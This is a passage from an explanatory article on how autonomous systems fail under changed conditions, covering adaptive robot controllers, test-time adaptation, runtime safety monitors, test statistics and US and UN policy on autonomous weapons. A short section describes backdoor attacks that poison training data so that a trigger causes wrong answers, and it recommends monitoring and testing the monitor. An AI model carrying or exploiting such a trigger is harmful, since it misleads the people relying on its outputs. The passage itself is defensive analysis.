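2. A second network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the robot's last half second of movements and commands. Like DAgger, this stage used the situations that the imperfect system itself got into, with the correct answers supplied by the simulator.

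On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the estimate updates ten times a second. The robot adapts without changing any weights, by inferring a hidden variable from the difference between the movement it commanded and the movement that occurred. This turns a concept shift back into a covariate shift, as a load sensor would for the ship's autopilot.

In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, the full Rapid Motor Adaptation system succeeded 73.5% of the time, close to the 76.2% for a policy given the true physical properties. A policy trained with domain randomisation alone, which never had estimates of those properties, succeeded 62.4% of the time. Rapid Motor Adaptation's policy was designed to rely on the estimates, and with them switched off its success rate fell to 52.1%, lower than with domain randomisation alone. Estimating the 17 properties directly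 gave only 56.5%, probably because several combinations of friction, load and motor strength produce the same movement.

The real robot weighed 12 kilograms and could carry another 12, twice the greatest load in training. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and went down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, although the training included no stairs. It had no camera, so it could respond to an obstacle only after touching it. It sometimes failed when stairs dropped suddenly or rocks blocked several legs at once. Adapting took half a second, which was too slow to prevent faster falls.

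### Later adaptive controllers

Researchers have since extended this approach to changes in the robot. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a network to estimate a robot's extra load and the range of movement left in each joint. In simulation, it identified a sudden change within 0.4 seconds. A real robot kept walking with one leg locked or with a 5-kilogram load, where controllers without adaptation failed. The tests were less severe than they sound because the load was within the training range of up to 7 kilograms, the robot walked straight ahead on flat ground, and the researchers restricted the joints through the control software instead of damaging them.

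*LocoFormer* (2025) uses a much longer history, which can include the robot's earlier falls. One policy controls legged and wheeled robots it was not trained on and copes with added weight and failed motors. It can do better on a second attempt than on the first, but this helps only if the robot still works after the first attempt.

*A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (Zhang, Loquercio and colleagues, 2024) describes one controller that flew quadrotors whose masses differed by a factor of 3.7. For RAPTOR, Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate policy for each, and then trained a single small network, with 2,084 parameters and a memory of recent flight, to imitate all of them. The network flew ten real quadrotors over a wider range of masses, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, with different motors, propellers and frames.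 One had more than twice the thrust-to-weight ratio of any quadrotor in training.

These results partly reflect how broad the training was. RAPTOR is designed to train on simulations of virtually every realistic quadrotor, so that a new aircraft seldom falls outside the training distribution. This approach is sensible when the possible changes are known, but it works less well for changes that nobody simulated.

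Adaptation is also not always worthwhile. In the simulated flights of *MetaTune* (2026), an adaptive controller was much steadier than a fixed one when wind twisted the aircraft strongly. In slow flight, the fixed controller did about as well, and slightly better in some cases with weak wind. Noisy measurements make an adaptive controller's estimates fluctuate, so the controller makes some unnecessary corrections. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) found a benefit on a real quadrotor carrying 35% extra weight, a change large enough for adaptation to help despite these corrections.

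### Test-time adaptation

A controller's prediction can be checked soon after each action, but an image classifier's usually cannot, so test-time adaptation of a classifier has to use some substitute for the correct answer. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, uses the classifier's own confidence.

Tent measures uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the confidence in class k. For two classes, confidences of 0.6 and 0.4 give an entropy of 0.67, and confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. For each batch of new images, Tent makes a small change to the network that lowers the average entropy. It changes only the layers that rescale the network's internal signals, using the averages and spreads of the new batch. This suits changes such as fog, which lowers the contrast of every image in a similar way. It needs no labels and no training data, and it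 can correct many errors if most of the network's answers are still right.

Entropy measures confidence, not accuracy, so lowering it can reinforce the network's mistakes. The earlier classifier labelled a tank on gravel as a truck with 93% confidence. Lowering the entropy pushes that figure towards 100%, and the update also affects how the network labels the next tank. A network that calls every object a truck with complete confidence has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

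Video makes this more likely. If a camera records only trucks for several minutes, every batch reinforces the answer "truck", and the network may become worse at recognising a tank when one appears. Monitoring confidence would not reveal the problem, because confidence has gone up. Developers can limit the damage by ignoring uncertain images, restricting how far the parameters can move or returning to the original network at intervals. None of these methods supplies the missing information about which answers were correct. For a classifier whose mistakes have serious consequences, a small sample of hand-labelled images is a much better guide.

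### The Simplex arrangement

Engineers can also limit the effects of a controller's errors without repairing the controller. In the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a high-performance controller runs the system in normal operation. A monitor tracks the system's state and switches to a simpler, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which the simpler one could not recover. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the monitor and the simple controller are correct. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which had a second flight controller based on the older 747's.

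The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the underwater vehicle moves at speed v, its simple controller can only brake, with deceleration a, and switching takes time τ. The monitor must act while the distance to the wall is still at least

vτ + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 2 metres per second, with a deceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared and a one-second delay, needs 22 metres to stop. If the monitor switches to the simple controller with less distance than that remaining, correct braking will not prevent a collision. If it switches much earlier, the vehicle will spend a lot of its time under the simple controller and be of little use.

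The arrangement protects against a bad command from the complex controller, but the monitor also relies on assumptions. If the assumed speed of sound were still 3.4% too high, the monitor would switch at a measured 22 metres when the wall was 21.3 metres away, and the vehicle would hit it at about 0.4 metres per second. A one-metre margin would prevent this. A heavier load that halved the deceleration would add 20 metres to the stopping distance, which no ordinary margin would cover. The backup and the monitor therefore need different sensors and assumptions from the main controller where possible, unlike Ariane 5's identical backup unit.

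### When no safe fallback exists

Many systems hand over to a person, who can use information that the software lacks. But the person needs time to understand what has gone wrong. If a driver who was not steering takes five seconds to look up and work out the situation, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute at most. Handover also tends to happen in the hardest conditions, to someone who has had little recent practice. Sometimes the system cannot reach a person in time. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to get from Mars to Earth, and Ingenuity's last flight lasted about half a minute. Heavy jamming may also cut a drone off from its operator.

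A safe stop is easiest for a machine that can stand still, such as a robot arm. A car can stop, but a stationary car in a fast lane is a danger. A quadrotor has to land, and landing requires the position estimate that may have caused the alarm. An aeroplane has to keep flying. A rocket cannot stop safely in its first minute of flight, so shutting down Ariane 5's inertial units was not a safe response to an error.

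When an attack can wait, the right fallback for a system that identifies targets is not to fire, which would have saved the Tornado. But an air defence battery that holds its fire against a real missile leaves the people it protects exposed.

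## Testing before use and setting limits on use

A system with no safe fallback has to be tested thoroughly before it enters service. But test results apply only to the conditions in the test, so whoever approves the system has to decide which conditions the results cover and limit its use to those conditions.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

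(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The bound holds only for the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 270 of the 300 trials took place on warm days and 30 on cold ones. A system that never fails on warm days but fails 9.5% of the time on cold ones would have a 5% chance of passing all 300. In a winter when half the days are cold, it would fail about 4.8% of the time, almost five times the bound. If all 300 trials had been on warm days, the result would put no limit on the failure rate in the cold.

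The trials also have to be independent. If testers make 30 runs at each of ten sites, and success depends entirely on the site, they have only ten independent trials and the bound is 26%. Replaying one recording 300 times through a fixed model counts as a single trial, because the output is the same each time.

Testing new versions until one passes weakens the evidence further. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If developers test 20 such versions, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Anyone judging a clean result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

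### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on a classifier's error in new conditions. For a rule h that sorts inputs into two classes,

e_use(h) ≤ e_train(h) + ½d + λ

Here e_train and e_use are the error rates in the training conditions and in use. The divergence, d, compares training inputs with inputs from use by how often two rules of the kind the developers are using disagree on each. Half of d is the largest difference between those two disagreement rates for any pair of such rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of e_train and e_use that any single rule of this kind can achieve.

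To prove the bound, let h\* be the rule with that lowest total. In use, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree in use at most ½d more often than in training, and in training they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Therefore

e_use(h) ≤ e_use(h\*) + e_train(h) + e_train(h\*) + ½d

and the two error rates for h\* add up to λ.

Developers can measure the first term with ordinary test data and estimate the second from unlabelled inputs. They cannot calculate λ without correct answers from the new conditions, because it includes an error rate under those conditions. Suppose a classifier has a 3% error rate, and a concept shift then reverses the correct answer for 20% of inputs. The inputs themselves do not change, so d is zero. Any rule must be wrong about those inputs either before or after the shift, so λ is at least 20%. The classifier's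 new error rate is between 17% and 23%, but a developer who assumed λ was negligible would still expect 3%.

If correct answers are available, measuring the error directly is simpler. Ten errors in 100 randomly chosen, labelled images from the new conditions would put the error rate between about 5% and 18%. The bound can also be too pessimistic to be useful. For a flexible network, ½d may be close to 1, which allows an error rate of almost 100% even if the network works well. The bound is most useful for showing the assumptions needed to estimate error from unlabelled data.

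### Choosing test conditions

Testers start by listing the conditions that could affect the result, such as temperature, light, terrain and the age of a sensor. Ten conditions at three levels each give 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 17.7 million runs, or about 34 years at one run a minute.

Testers therefore have to choose a sample. About 15 well-chosen runs can include every pair of levels, such as cold with darkness, which is enough to find a failure that always occurs when two particular conditions meet. If a failure occurs only when three conditions are at particular levels, a random combination has a one in 27 chance of including them, and testers need about 80 random runs for a 95% chance of trying them. For five conditions, they need about 730. An intermittent failure would take more runs.

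Testing 300 random combinations without a failure would again give an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate, but that rate is an average over all 59,049 combinations. The system could fail every time in about 590 of them, and the test would still have a 5% chance of missing them all. A unit stationed where one of those combinations is normal would have a system that failed in its usual conditions. Testers should therefore add runs for the conditions users expect most often and those in which a failure would do the most harm.

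Simulation can cover many more combinations of conditions than physical trials. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) proposes combining evidence from models and tests with different levels of realism. For example, testers could search thousands of combinations in a simulator, then try the worst ones on real equipment. They should also try some that the simulator predicts are safe, because it will miss failures whose causes it doesn't model.

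The paper also explains why it is not enough to check that tests have run every line of code, as programmers often do. A neural network can run the same lines for every image, so this check reveals little about which images the network gets wrong. One alternative, DeepTest, looks for errors by changing the brightness, contrast, rotation and scale of images. Small changes of this kind usually leave the correct answer the same, so testers do not need new labels.

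The company that built a model may not share its training data with government testers. Without the data, the testers can't be sure which test conditions it doesn't cover.

Opponents can cause failures that no list of natural conditions would cover. In a backdoor attack, an opponent alters some of the training data so that a chosen trigger, such as a particular mark on a vehicle, later causes a wrong answer. The National Academies consider it intractable to test for every possible trigger and recommend protecting the training data and monitoring the system in use. Testers can check the monitor by making the model fail in a simulated attack and seeing whether the monitor detects the failure.

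### Holding out whole conditions

Developers usually test a model on examples they kept out of its training. If they choose these at random, the test set will contain the same places, days and cameras as the training set. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the best accuracy on radar images of vehicles was 96% when the test images were chosen at random, but 34% when they came from new scenes.

A better test holds out all the data from one condition, such as a site. With data from five sites, developers can train on four, test on the fifth and repeat this until each site has been the test site once. They should report the lowest score as well as the average. Scores of 95%, 94%, 93%, 90% and 60% average 86%, but the 60% shows that the system could do much worse than that at a new site.

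Five sites are still a small sample. If they were chosen at random from the places where the system would be used, and it passed at all five, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of sites where it fails would be 45%. Thousands more images from the same five sites would not lower that figure. The sites also stop being a fair test if developers keep adjusting the model to improve its scores on them, so testers should keep at least one site secret until the final test.

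### Retesting after an update

An update can improve a system's average performance while making it worse in some conditions. Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong. Retraining corrects 70 of those errors but introduces 50 new ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8%. If the test set contains 100 images of snow and all 50 new errors are among them, the update has made the classifier much less useful in winter. Testers can find this by comparing the two versions' results on each image.

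The old version remains in use during retesting. In the earlier example of changing paint patterns, taking three weeks to update the model left it out of date 38% of the time. Adding a week of testing would raise that to 50%. Automated tests can shorten the delay, but they can use only cases that somebody has already collected.

A supplier can also invalidate test results by changing a model without telling the user. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires US government agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

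### Turning test results into limits

Limits on use can keep a system close to its tested conditions and restrict how many chances it has to make a mistake. Suppose an autonomous weapon wrongly selects one in 1,000 harmless vehicles, and there are two harmless vehicles per square kilometre. It will make an average of 0.02 wrong selections if it searches 10 square kilometres, and two if it searches 1,000.

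The limit reduces the expected number of mistakes but not the error rate for each vehicle. It also relies on an assumption about the density of civilian traffic, which might rise suddenly if people flee a nearby town. A time limit helps because the information used to plan an attack has less time to become outdated.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how a target can change in a short time. A commander sends drones to attack a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval allows the drones to search the area for individual tanks. Keeping the drones within the area would not settle this, because a tank they find there may not have belonged to the formation.

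### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires realistic testing of both kinds, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. It also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or get more input from the operator. Testers must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI system with new data.

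Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified weapon needs a new review if any of the following differs substantially from what the officials approved:

- its algorithms
- its missions
- its operating environment
- its targets
- the countermeasures it is likely to face

This is a good list of the ways distribution shift can affect a weapon, but the directive does not define "substantially". A move from desert to forest would probably count as a substantial change. A gradual change in the mix of civilian vehicles might not, although it could cause more false alarms. The directive also requires monitoring for changes in the environment, the data and the way a weapon is used, but somebody has to decide when a change is large enough to require new tests.

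The directive also does not set a maximum failure rate. It calls for "sufficient confidence" that testing has minimised failures, and it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A single maximum rate would make little sense for both a defensive gun on a ship and a drone searching a city, but without a rate for each weapon, nobody can work out whether that weapon needs 300 trials or 30,000.

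Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review, including many operator-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against missiles. An air defence system used as Patriot was in 2003 would probably be exempt. The exemption is reasonable when an attack leaves no time to consult anyone, but the loss of the Tornado shows that defensive systems can also make fatal mistakes. The testing requirements still apply to exempt weapons.

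The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. Urgency is a good reason to decide quickly, but conditions are most likely to differ from those in earlier tests when a war is new.

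### The revision ordered in 2026

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dates the order to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. No revised directive seems to have become public. EPIC thinks the order pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

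On testing, the order is more demanding than EPIC's title suggests. It requires AI systems to be reliable, which it defines as working without failure "under given conditions", and robust, or able to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can measure reliability by sampling the given conditions. They can also test robustness in some unfamiliar conditions, but success in snow would not show that a system can cope with a sandstorm. An agency could therefore have good evidence that a system is reliable but little evidence that it is robust.

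Just Security recommends that the revision define a "specific target group" more clearly and cover newer uses of AI. In the Iran war, AI automated or advised on steps before and after firing, which a policy centred on individual weapons may not cover. A recommendation based on an outdated record, as at Minab, can lead to a strike on the wrong target even if the weapon has passed every test.

### Who checks the tests

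The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, it also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service and helps arrange monitoring meant to show when the weapon needs more tests.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut from 94 to about 45, arguing that some of its work was redundant. The military services run many tests themselves, but the cut left fewer people outside the weapons programmes to question which conditions a test had left out.

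The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the renamed agency that investigated the Patriot failure at Dhahran, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operational conditions.
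- Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The first result is not necessarily bad, because a team that found risks may have tested more carefully than one that found none. The third is more worrying, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The sample is also small. Even if GAO had chosen the ten projects at random, the share of all projects with an official who would give the third answer could be from about 7% to 65%.

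The Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI are a memo rather than a binding instruction. The division that helps teach staff about them had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO recommended fixing the shortage.

### Faster approval for new weapons

Recent Pentagon policy aims to shorten approvals for equipment that stops hostile drones. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (ExecutiveGov) describes a memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. The memo bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It also requires them to use existing test results from other parts of the government to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports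 that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

Reusing test results avoids unnecessary repeat testing when the conditions are the same. But two bases can face the same model of drone in very different surroundings. A detector tested in an empty desert might raise many more false alarms beside a city with many birds and delivery drones. Anyone reusing results should therefore compare the surroundings as well as the threat.

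The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. That is sensible, because people on an unprotected base may be killed while officials wait for another test. Limited approval can reduce both risks, and the memo allows conditional or temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

For autonomous weapons in general, Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September to prepare a new military command by October 2027. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They add that nobody will declare a system ready "on paper".

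Combat provides the real conditions that other tests can only imitate. The Mark 14 torpedo shows the danger of relying on a laboratory's records, but also the danger of finding faults in combat. Combat records can be incomplete too. A unit will usually notice when a drone crashes but may never learn that a vehicle it destroyed was civilian, so a system could appear successful because nobody counted its worst errors.

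Who judges the evidence also matters. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal for a similar command with its own authority over operational testing. Its testers would know how units intended to use the weapons. However, the command would be judging weapons whose use it was created to speed up, so it would have less reason than an outside office to look for conditions in which they fail. Newport had the same conflict of interest when it developed and tested torpedoes.

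### Testing, limits and human judgement

Directive 3000.09 reflects the view that testing, limits on use and "appropriate levels of human judgment" can make autonomous weapons acceptable. According to Just Security, the US government explained in 2016 that it deliberately gave the appropriate level no fixed definition because it depends on the situation. An operator doesn't have to control a weapon constantly.

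Some companies also limit what their weapons may do. Anduril, an American arms company, makes drones that can find and track targets by themselves. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. Such a rule makes it less risky for a military to use software outside its best-tested conditions, but the operator needs enough time and independent information to notice a mistake, and the Patriot crew in 2003 had neither.

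The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that autonomous weapons are too hard to predict for this approach to be enough. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC warns that this makes it difficult to comply with the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

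*Known Unknowns*, UNIDIR's 2021 report on data problems in military autonomous systems, argues that war is too varied and changeable for any set of training and test data to represent fully, and that opponents deliberately supply misleading inputs. Developers can therefore know that a system will sometimes fail without knowing in which situations.

Defenders of testing can reply that commanders don't need to predict every outcome. Commanders can't say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter and can keep them away from civilians. The comparison works when tests have measured the pattern of a weapon's errors, but it is much weaker for a classifier in a new city, where the error rate may be unknown. Limits on use are therefore most convincing when they keep a weapon away from civilians altogether, so that safety depends less on the classifier.

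In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, but accepted that the weapons might eventually be important for national defence. Anthropic's objection was narrower than the ICRC's. Better test results could in principle answer it, but they would not answer the ICRC's objection to weapons that target people.

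### People also make mistakes

A common reply to these objections is that people also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes one he made in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan and was 20 hours into a battle. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was approaching, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers.

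The reports agreed but were wrong, as repeated images of the same misleading shadow can be. Ramos thinks software that compared the sources and flagged contradictions might have helped. But he opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that this decision requires judgement, which more data and computing power can't supply.

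Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in controlled airspace, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. The Patriot accidents are evidence against this, because both aircraft were in airspace under military control and the system still misclassified them as missiles. A simple background makes an object easier to detect but does not always show whose it is.

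Soldiers make mistakes, which is a good reason not to compare software with a perfect soldier. To show that software is safer, testers would have to give software and soldiers the same task in the same difficult conditions. The published figures for Maven do not allow this comparison.

Drones with a lower average error rate than soldiers might still carry a greater risk of many failures at once. Whereas tired soldiers make different mistakes from one another, 1,000 drones with the same network may all make the same mistake on the first day of snow. But developers can correct all 1,000 with one update, if somebody discovers the fault and the update reaches the drones.

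### The UN talks in November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in Geneva, a group of government experts agreed on possible elements of new rules. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement based on those elements.

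The conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. Countries instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC considered the outcome a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October.

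The conference decides by consensus, so a few countries can block a proposal that most support. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed tighter limits and that the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty. Ukraine, which is using and developing such technology in a war, was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

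The existing laws of war continue to apply to autonomous weapons during the two years of talks. The experts could still recommend a binding agreement in 2028, but opposing countries could again block it.
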